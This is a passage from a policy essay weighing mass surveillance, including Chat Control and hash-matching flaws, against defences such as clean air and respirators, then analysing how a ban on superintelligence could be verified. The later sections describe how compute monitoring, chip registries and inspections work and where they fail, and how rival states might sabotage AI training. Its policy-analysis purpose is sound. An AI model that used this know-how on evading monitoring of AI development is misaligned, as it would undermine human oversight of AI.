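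The main benefit of using a forgetful AI in the Panopticon would be that it left no archive of everyone's life for a future government to search. But false alarms would still expose innocent people's lives to officers. Even if the software flagged only one innocent person in a million each day, officers would look at about 3 million people in a year. A monitoring system therefore has to be accurate to protect privacy.

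### Watching the watchers

Nielsen asks whether anyone could design surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". The word "provably" refers to very strong guarantees, some institutional rather than mathematical because no theorem can cover everything that happens in the real world.

Nielsen is somewhat encouraged that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done little harm to individuals, considering how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen. He also points out that past surveillance systems have mostly had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among organizations with different motives. There may therefore be plenty of easy improvements that nobody has tried.

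This is more of a research programme than a design, and Nielsen doesn't claim otherwise. The comparison with Apple is also weaker than it looks because Apple, as he acknowledges, doesn't have the power of life and death over him, while a state running the Panopticon would. Competition may be hard to arrange, since Nielsen describes surveillance as more naturally a monopoly than computing. Dividing the work seems more promising, and SecureDNA's key servers are a small working example.

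The science-fiction writer David Brin would use reciprocal transparency, or mutual watching, instead of hiding the data. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras everywhere. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those in police headquarters. Brin expected the cameras to come whether or not people wanted them, so he thought citizens should insist on being able to watch the authorities in return.

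The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *The Myth of the 'Transparent Society'* (2008) that sharing information equally doesn't help much when power is unequal. If a police officer demands your identification, you gain little by seeing the officer's, because only the officer has the power to arrest. Schneier seems right. Opening every camera to the public would also let stalkers follow their victims and attackers check where the police were.

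A narrower version of Brin's idea survives the objection. A state could keep citizens' data hidden but publish what its officers do, including how many records they open, how many alarms are false and how often they use force. Citizens still couldn't arrest the officers, but journalists and courts could use the published information to scrutinise them. The American phone-records programme, by contrast, ran for years before the public knew enough to debate it.

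### The fight over Europe's private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed requiring online services to search for images of child sexual abuse, even in messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. The European Union has been arguing about the proposal, which critics call Chat Control, for more than four years. The plan is a useful test for a narrow mandate because almost everyone supports the ban and the argument is about how to enforce it.

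Both the European Parliament and the member states eventually rejected mandatory scanning of encrypted messages. According to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), the Parliament wants judge-approved searches of individual users, limited to known images. The Council, which represents the member states, wants to let companies keep scanning everyone if they choose to. A temporary law that the EU revived in July 2026 allows this until April 2028. It covers services such as Outlook, Gmail and Instagram, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026), but not end-to-end encrypted messages.

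The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law too. That agreement now looks less secure. The journalist Markus Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) describes a draft by Ireland, which chairs the Council, that leaked on 1 December and would no longer explicitly exempt encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that companies could then scan messages on people's own devices. Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, though they still disagree about important points.

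In client-side scanning, software on the phone checks a picture before encryption, and nobody else sees the picture unless it matches. By 1 December, 594 researchers from 34 countries had signed a letter against it. In *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), they compare it to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. The user doesn't control the software, and it can send private material to a company or the police whenever it finds a match, even a mistaken one.

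Matching pictures is also much less reliable than matching DNA. Changing one pixel would defeat an exact comparison, so scanners use perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures the same or nearly the same tag. The letter warns that people can easily alter an image to avoid a match, and that attackers can make innocent-looking images that do match. Someone could send those images around and get hundreds of thousands of users falsely accused.

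Apple ran into this problem with a system that used many of the best privacy tools. In 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare each photo's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with those of known abuse images before uploading the photo to its storage service. Each match would give Apple one share of a key, and Apple could open the matching photos only after about 30 matches. An image could go on the list only if child-safety organizations in at least two countries had it. Within weeks, outsiders had produced different pictures with the same hash, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. The 30-match threshold would have protected against random errors, because an innocent person is very unlikely to have 30 false matches. A similar threshold wouldn't work for pathogens, because a state that waited for 30 suspicious signs might act too late.

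Europe's politicians also disagree about what to look for. At least nine member states want companies to be able to search for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. Software can't match these against a list of known images, so it has to classify the content itself. The researchers argue in their letter that nobody can yet build a reliable system of this kind with an error rate below a few per cent. If Europeans sent a billion pictures a day, software with a 2 per cent error rate would flag 20 million innocent ones daily. For matching known images, the industry often quotes an error rate of one in a trillion, which would mean one false alarm in nearly three years at the same volume. But Vera Wilde notes in Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (2026) that nobody has published the method behind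 that figure.

Wilde goes further and argues that software for finding new material cannot have a well-defined error rate, because no set of correct answers exists to test it against. This seems too strong. Reviewers can count false alarms by checking what the software flags, and developers can hold back some known images to see whether the software finds them. But, as with the Panopticon, those tests wouldn't show how often the software misses people who are trying to evade it.

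Even when software correctly identifies an abuse image, the owner of the account that posted it may be innocent. In 2024 specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked people's social media accounts and used them to post abuse images. The office has thirteen prosecutors for this work, and they had to read each case before dropping it.

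### Force, secret lists and new dangers

Encryption can control who sees the evidence, but not what the police do next. Even a perfectly private monitoring system could lead police to send armed officers to the wrong house. The privacy protections might make such mistakes harder to correct, since a suspect can't easily challenge a match with a secret list. Requiring both a judge and a regulator to agree before an officer can open a record may also take longer than the four minutes available for a decision when a weapon takes three hours to assemble. A state in a hurry would be tempted to let software give both approvals automatically, which would make the split key useless as a safeguard.

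The list creates a different danger, because a system that privately searches for one kind of content can be made to search for others just as privately. The researchers' letter gives the example of a government that searches messages for memes that mock it. Adding an entry to a list is far easier than recruiting thousands of informers, and if the list is secret, the public may never notice the change. Trask and colleagues admit that enforcing an information flow precisely doesn't make the flow a good one.

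Cryptography can provide some protection against improper entries. The law could require several independent organizations to sign every new entry, and zero-knowledge proofs could show that they had done so without revealing the entry. The state could also publish the number of entries and delay new ones until an outside panel had examined them. SecureDNA's option of hiding each scientist's additions from the others would work against these checks, since the people best able to spot an improper entry wouldn't see it. These measures would make it hard for one corrupt official to misuse the system, but they would do little to stop a legislature that openly votes to lengthen the list or a government that controls all the organizations whose signatures it needs.

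A list also has to describe the danger in advance. SecureDNA can extend its list somewhat by predicting which variants of a known pathogen would still work, but no list could have included easy nukes before somebody thought of them. A government worried about inventions like that would need software to interpret whatever people did in their kitchens and garages.

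## Can better defences make the surveillance unnecessary?

An air filter removes a virus from a room whoever released it and whatever they were planning. The case for watching everyone assumes that no defence of this kind can do much once an attack has begun. If a defence could limit the harm, the police could afford to miss far more attackers:

expected deaths = attempts × share the police miss × deaths per success

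Suppose 8,300 people each try once, and each success kills a billion people. The police can miss only about one attempt in 6,900 before expected deaths reach 1.2 billion, Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. If a defence cut the deaths from each success to a million, the police could miss about one in seven. At 100,000 deaths per success, expected deaths would stay below the threshold even if the police stopped nobody. The police would still need to stop attempts, because hundreds of millions of people could die, but they wouldn't need to be almost perfect.

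### Getting the protection first

Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. He thinks this is worthwhile even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order still matters. Ideally the protection arrives before the danger, but if it can't, a shorter gap still helps. For example, if the chance of disaster is 1 per cent every month until the protection is ready, shortening the gap from five years to four lowers the total risk from 45 per cent to 38 per cent.

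To follow this principle, people need some idea of which inventions are dangerous before they make them. Bostrom therefore changes his urn so that the balls have textures that hint at their colours. He also connects some balls with elastic bands, so that drawing one drags out others. Such links are a serious problem in biology, where cheaper DNA synthesis helps both vaccine developers and attackers. Air filters and better monitoring of outbreaks are easier cases, and Bostrom would promote both.

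Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a political programme in 2023. In an update, *d/acc* (2025), he calls it decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Bostrom's principle would allow a world government to run all the protective technology, whereas Buterin wants defences that work without putting anyone in charge. He uses Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of what to avoid.

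Buterin objects to central control mainly because the centre may be the source of the danger. He says that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic (which is disputed), that the World Health Organization took years to accept that the virus was airborne, and that compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a political backlash. But he criticizes people who want to decentralize technology without caring whether it favours attack. If attacking is easy, someone can take power by offering the public protection and then keep it permanently.

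Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months. Filters clean most indoor air, pocket testers detect the virus, and about 60 per cent of people follow simple advice about masks and staying at home. Although the scenario is fictional, the arithmetic behind it is sound.

### An outbreak that shrinks

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks if the number is below one. Suppose that each case of a new disease infects three others. Two independent measures, each of which cuts transmission by 45 per cent, bring the number down to

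3 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.91

The table shows what happens if an attacker infects 1,000 people.

| Measures in place | People each case infects | New cases after ten rounds of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59 million |
| One | 1.65 | 150,000 |
| Both | 0.91 | 380 |

With both measures, the outbreak ends after about 10,800 infections. If the disease kills half the people it infects, about 5,400 die. Even if all 8,300 attackers succeeded, the death toll would be about 45 million, which is more than most wars have killed but less than a twentieth of Bostrom's threshold. If there were only 83 attackers, about 450,000 people would die. Without the two measures, a single attacker might kill billions.

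This result is fragile. If both measures are missing from the places where a fifth of infections happen, each case infects 1.33 others and the outbreak grows. A disease as contagious as measles, where each case can infect 12 or more people, would need five such measures instead of two.

The measures must also work in different ways. Suppose filters cut the concentration of virus in the air by 45 per cent. Adding ultraviolet lamps that remove virus at the same rate would raise the total cut only to 62 per cent, because the lamps would treat air that the filters had already partly cleaned. Each case would then infect 1.14 others. Combining cleaner air with masks should come closer to the full 70 per cent.

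### What do real measures achieve?

The evidence for cleaner indoor air is encouraging but mostly observational. In late 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared 169 primary schools in Georgia. Covid was 35 per cent less common in schools that brought in more fresh air than in schools that made no improvements, and 48 per cent less common in schools that also used filters. In Italy's Marche region, researchers found at least 74 per cent fewer infections in classrooms with good mechanical ventilation, although only 316 of more than 10,000 classrooms had such systems. Schools with better air may also have taken other precautions. A small randomized trial of air purifiers in residents' bedrooms in Australian care homes found no clear overall fall in respiratory infections, perhaps because residents also caught them elsewhere in the building.

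Air purifiers are cheap. Two $300 units for a class of 25, replaced every five years, would cost about $5 per pupil per year, or $13 including $200 a year for new filters and electricity.

Far-ultraviolet light kills microbes but barely penetrates the skin or eyes, so lamps can treat the air while people are in the room. In a room-sized test chamber in Britain, five lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98 per cent within minutes, even though the researchers kept releasing more. Nobody has yet shown a similar fall in human infections. A randomized trial of older ultraviolet devices in South Australian care homes found at most a modest benefit. The lamps also produce some ozone and still cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

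Masks work only when people wear them. A trial in Bangladesh covered about 340,000 adults in 600 villages, some of which received free masks and encouragement to use them. In those villages, proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic Covid fell by about 9 per cent. Reusable rubber respirators, which cost around $30, protect the wearer much better. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted one reduces the airborne particles the wearer breathes in by 90 per cent. Wearing one for half of all risky contacts would by itself cut transmission by 45 per cent.

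These results suggest that controlling the epidemic in the example would be possible but not easy. If filters and ventilation achieved the 48 per cent reduction found in Georgia and masks the 9 per cent found in Bangladesh, each case would still infect 1.4 others. Replacing the masks with respirators worn in half of risky contacts would lower that number to 0.86.

Sequencing the genetic material in sewage can give people an earlier warning to put on their respirators, though it doesn't stop transmission itself. In San Diego, it detected new Covid variants up to two weeks before tests on patients did. In 2022, sewage tests in London showed that poliovirus was spreading before anyone there was known to be paralysed, and the government offered vaccines to about a million children. America's national sewage programme cost about $125 million a year in 2025, or less than 40 cents per person. Sewage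 testing also protects privacy fairly well, because a sample from a treatment plant mixes waste from thousands of people. Finding a completely new virus is harder, since its genes may be a tiny fraction of the genetic material in the sample.

Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine about nine weeks later. Britain approved a vaccine in December, after trials showed it to be 95 per cent effective against symptomatic disease. An international coalition now aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If each round of infection takes five days, 100 days is 20 rounds. A disease that triples every round would have reached almost everyone by then. One that grows by only 20 per cent per round would have grown 38-fold, which leaves time for a vaccine to help.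 Funding is also unreliable. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to design.

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. This is a strong objection to relying on vaccines, because each new disease needs its own. It is a weaker objection to filters and respirators, which work on almost any airborne particle. But an attacker could choose a disease that spreads by another route, or one that causes no symptoms until it has infected millions of people.

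### When both sides spend more

Whether defence can win also depends on how much each side invests. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that equal increases in investment by attackers and defenders often help attackers at first and defenders later.

Their clearest example is a search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to have

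A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender have each found only a few flaws, they have usually found different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left for the attacker. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because they use similar AI tools, the defender does better at every stage.

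The same thing happens when an army guards a border. A small army leaves gaps that invaders can exploit, but a large enough one can cover the whole line. Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
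- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but one local success is enough to do real harm.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors can miss and interfere with each other. Suppose each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at every missile. About 9 per cent of the missiles get through. If the attacker fires ten missiles, an average of 0.9 get through. If both sides increase their arsenals tenfold, the average rises to 9.

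Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later research. Clean air seems to meet the conditions reasonably well for airborne viruses, since the number of buildings is large but finite. But if attackers can keep inventing diseases that spread in new ways, defenders may never cover every route.

### Software as a test

Software is the best current test of this theory, because AI is rapidly making both attackers and defenders more capable. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but attacks had not risen as much.

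In November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using automated hacking tools with AI models that search exhaustively and cost little to run. The tools are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though future versions may be stealthier.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice someone has to fix it, and AI has recently been finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. If both sides find all ten flaws in the example but the maintainers have time to fix only four, the attacker can use the other six. A patch also protects nobody until users install it, and attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. Better tools for finding flaws may therefore hurt defenders until they get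 better at fixing them.

The NCSC's own account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is more reassuring. As Martin reports, none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" the agency had seen. An AI tool might take minutes to find a forgotten password or key that nobody would otherwise have noticed for years. Organizations can fix such mistakes without anyone monitoring potential hackers. But this security advice is old, and the attacks succeed because many organizations still don't follow it.

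The evidence is also changing quickly. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Two AI models had just beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. Nobody was actively defending the network, so the test doesn't show how the models would fare against an alert security team. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC wants organizations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. Models this capable may be able to exploit flaws that good practice doesn't cover.

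Defenders may struggle to expand fast enough. Some security companies are turning away customers because they can't handle the rise in attacks (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*), though others disagree that there is a problem.

So far, this looks like the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, when more investment helps attackers. Defenders may do better later, when AI can both find and fix most flaws. Society can probably survive a few bad years of hacking while it waits, but maybe not a few bad years of engineered pandemics.

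### Does every danger have an antidote?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks Bostrom underestimates how much technological progress can protect people. In Bostrom's original urn, each ball is a separate surprise, but one invention can make another harmless, as when a vaccine protects people from a new pathogen. Tabarrok argues that if every black ball has a white ball that neutralizes it, the safest policy may be to draw balls faster and many at a time.

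His simplest example is an urn with one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50 per cent chance that the black ball comes first and destroys them, but if they draw both together, they are safe. Faster progress also helps when the danger comes first, because it shortens the time people have to survive before they find the antidote.

Drawing many balls at once helps much less in a larger urn. Suppose the urn contains 100 balls, including one danger and its only antidote. Drawing ten at a time instead of one reduces the chance of getting the danger before the antidote from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent.

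The argument about speed is stronger. Suppose an antidote takes ten years of research after the danger appears, and the chance of disaster is 2 per cent each year until the antidote is deployed. If deployment is immediate, the total risk is 18 per cent, and doubling the speed of research cuts the wait to five years and the risk to about 10 per cent. But if deployment takes another 15 years however fast research goes, doubling the speed of research reduces the risk only from 40 to 33 per cent. Attackers have an advantage here because one person can use a new weapon immediately, while defenders have to install filters in millions of buildings.

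Tabarrok also doubts that governments can slow down only the dangerous research. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers would probably stop companies from making fuel for power stations, while North Korea might ignore it. Rules against dangerous biology could delay vaccines. These are good reasons to keep restrictions narrow, but they don't show that speeding everything up is safe.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that every danger has an antidote. Tabarrok supports it by estimating that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, so it seems almost certain to him that each black ball has an antidote among them. But the number of harmless inventions is little evidence that any of them can stop a particular weapon. A billion improvements to toasters and telephones would not protect anyone from a nuclear explosion. He also assumes that a civilization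 with every possible technology would be safe, which is close to what he needs to prove.

Bostrom replies that destruction might keep its advantage over defence even when technology is fully developed, as he suspects it may with nuclear weapons. If no protection is possible and nobody loses the ability to make the weapon, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

Tabarrok suggests that people could construct blast-resistant buildings or live much further apart. Living further apart would limit the damage from each bomb. A 10-kilotonne bomb wrecks ordinary houses within roughly 1.5 kilometres, an area of about 7 square kilometres. In Manhattan, around 200,000 people live in an area that size. If the world's population were spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, about 430 would. Even 8,300 bombs would then destroy the homes of fewer than 4 million people.

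But this defence would mean abandoning every city, as people do in the optimistic version of Bostrom's easy-nukes story. A defence is not much use if it does nearly as much damage as the attack. Stronger buildings would save some people, but they would also have to withstand heat and radiation, and nothing nearby would survive a bomb assembled inside one. Nuclear explosions therefore seem to fail Garfinkel and Dafoe's first condition.

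### Who pays, and can people refuse?

A shop owner who installs filters protects customers' families, neighbours and colleagues, but none of them pays the owner for it. Nielsen points out that many kinds of safety are roughly public goods, so markets provide too little of them. He thinks Bostrom and Buterin leave open how to make protecting people profitable.

Charity helps, but it falls far short of what is needed. Gitcoin's *d acc market map* reports that two of Buterin's funds, Balvi and Kanro, have given more than $400 million to work such as open-source biosecurity and indoor air quality. That is about 5 cents for each person in the world. If cleaning the air in every room a person uses cost five times as much as in the classroom example, the cost would be $65 per person per year. That is less than half of the $140 Bostrom supposes for the Panopticon, and people would also catch fewer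 ordinary colds and flu, but the worldwide total would still be about $540 billion a year.

Buterin is interested in quadratic funding, which directs a shared pot of money towards projects that many people support. In the basic version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets $100. Buterin admits that this can become a popularity contest in which unglamorous projects lose, which might leave ventilation ducts underfunded.

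He also suggests making owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and causes a catastrophe. Liability would give them a reason to secure it, but the judgment-proof problem would remain, since no small company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Governments will probably have to pay for much of the protection. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

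Defences could take anywhere from hours to decades to deploy. A software company can send a patch to a billion devices overnight, but builders have to improve ventilation one building at a time. The United States banned new lead water pipes in 1986, and millions of old ones were still in use almost forty years later. Portable air purifiers and stockpiled respirators would be much quicker to deploy than better ventilation, so a government that needs protection soon should probably start with those.

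Universal defence would involve some compulsion. A government could require clean air in schools, shops and offices, as it already requires fire exits, and send inspectors to check. This would impose costs on millions of people who had done nothing suspicious. But the inspectors would examine the ventilation, not what people did or said, and the usual penalty would be a fine. Compulsory masks and vaccines are more intrusive, and Buterin's warning about a backlash applies to them.

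A defence with spare strength can also still work if some people refuse it. If each of the two measures cut transmission by 60 per cent instead of 45, the outbreak would still shrink slightly even if both were missing from the places where a fifth of infections happen. The Panopticon has no such margin, because if a fifth of the world's people refused to wear its tags, 1.66 billion people would be unwatched and any of them could be an attacker.

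## How intrusive would a ban on dangerous AI development have to be?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that there may be no good defence against superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

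Whether AI is dangerous enough to justify a ban is a separate question. If governments banned training AI above some level, they could start by inspecting large data centers, without inspecting people's homes. How long that would be enough depends mainly on how quickly the computing power needed to make a dangerous AI falls.

### Why it looks easy at first

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computation in a model's initial training as a proxy for danger, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, but anyone with access to the computers can count the calculations.

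Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. Finishing within a year would take about 32,000 chips, which would have cost around $1 billion in 2025. Each H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so the chips would draw as much power as a fair-sized town. Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s.

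The chips also come from very few companies, which arguably makes their supply even easier to control than uranium's. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need.

Enforcers would also have few potential violators to watch. If 30 organizations could each afford one attempt, enforcers would have to miss no more than one attempt in 285 to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. That standard is demanding, but much easier to meet than one in 79,000. Most of these organizations also have money to lose and no wish to destroy the world, so the threat of punishment should deter them more than it would Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

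### How would inspectors check?

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors need to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners declare, and that nobody is hiding any others. The paper describes six largely independent "layers" of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that take measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

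The first step would be a registry listing each chip's serial number, owner and location. A trusted server could check the location by sending a message that only that chip can answer. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. But the check can't locate a chip whose reply is slow, and it never shows who is using the chip. Scher and colleagues add that existing chips would need new software for this, which owners could refuse to install and a determined government could probably defeat.

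Power sensors let inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre has done and compare it with what the owner declared. As with counting plutonium, a small percentage error at a large plant can hide a large amount. If a data centre can do 10²⁷ operations a year and the estimate is off by 1 per cent, the owner could hide 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the limit that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would normally set for training a new model.

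Inspectors would therefore want to know what the chips are calculating. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to do this without exposing the owner's secrets. One version would work roughly like this:

1. A device on the network makes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each piece of data that passes between the chips. The owner can't change the data later without spoiling the match.
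2. The owner sends the full data and code to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together and neither can spy on.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, and then test whether the work followed the rules.
4. The inspectors receive only the result.

The neutral computers can check a random sample of the work instead of repeating all of it. If forbidden training made up 1 per cent of the pieces of work, checking 500 pieces at random would give a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one that was forbidden.

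Alternatively, the chip itself could produce a signed record of the code it ran. Some leading chips already have security features that help with this. But Harack and colleagues think adding new features would take years, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. They are more hopeful about separate devices, which might take only months to build and install.

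Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology, and it works best against large projects. If 200 people work on a secret training run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 87 per cent. With a team of three, the chance is 3 per cent.

Combining the layers would help a lot. If each independently missed one violation in five, all six together would miss only about one in 15,600. The three that rely on people would together miss one in 125, which isn't good enough even for 30 potential violators. Governments could use only those three soon, because Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that countries couldn't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after about five years of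 serious effort.

These checks would be intrusive for AI companies but barely affect anyone else. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for months. They still worry about leaked secrets and concentrated power. One of their suggestions is that several countries must agree before anyone uses the system to switch off chips.

### A treaty with two inspectors in the room

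The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further. The United States and China would run it through a council on which each had a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. Its limits depend on the number of computing operations.

| Activity | Rule | Time it would take 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
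| Training with more than 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Banned | More than 73 days |

The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. Otherwise the limits are strict. Several well-known models from 2025 took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. For anything in the middle band, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the data centre, approve the training in writing, and check that the code used only techniques on an approved list.

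Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect very few private individuals. Owners could keep using their chips remotely to run existing models. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Even broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

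The treaty gives countries 120 days to find and register all these clusters. That seems unrealistic, since Scher and colleagues themselves expect, in an appendix, that registering the smallest ones will take until the second year.

The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow people to train it across many scattered sites, or improve AI chips. The technical body would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. An agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organizations.

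How many people this would affect depends on whom the authorities choose to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring 70,000 people would mean watching about one person in 119,000 worldwide. That is far from a Panopticon, but it would seriously burden those 70,000 people, most of whom would be doing nothing wrong.

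A 1946 US law offers some precedent for banning ideas. It makes information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violates free speech. A ban on AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field.

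### Who can use force?

A country could demand an inspection of a suspicious site, and if the council agreed unanimously, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. As long as the council's only members are the United States and China, each could block an inspection of its own territory. Bernard Baruch refused to accept this kind of veto in 1946.

Any member could take what the treaty calls protective actions, without the council's permission, if it had "credible evidence" that someone was breaking the main rules or was about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the member should first try milder measures such as sanctions. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it couldn't annex territory or use the attack to change the target country's government. The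 other members would promise not to retaliate.

Countries that never joined could also be targets. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable all its large clusters. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

Stating all this openly could deter cheating and limit how far a strike goes. But I doubt a nuclear power would keep a promise not to retaliate after missiles hit its data centres. Requiring "credible evidence" is also a weak safeguard, since the governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 thought they had it. The treaty allows the council to review an attack, but only afterwards.

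### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states will restrain each other even without a treaty. If one country seems close to building superintelligence, its rivals will fear that it might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate everyone else. They can therefore be expected to sabotage the project, and a government that knows this has less reason to start one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

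*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly severe responses. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly interfere with a rival's AI training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities to reduce the danger to civilians.

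Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because countries would cheat if nobody could verify compliance or threaten force. This is a good objection, but it applies less to the draft treaty, which has inspectors and permits air strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, so that states don't attack data centres that merely run ordinary services. The main difference between the two proposals is that the treaty is meant to settle what is forbidden before anyone attacks.

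Deterrence by sabotage would require less policing at home, since no government would have to register its citizens' chips or approve their research. But it would involve a lot of spying on foreigners. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest breaking into AI developers' phones and workplace messages.

It may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would need security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made secret sabotage impossible, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Sabotage also works only against projects that rivals can find, which is easy for a data centre with 32,000 chips but hard for a project in somebody's spare room.

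### Slower, but not stopped

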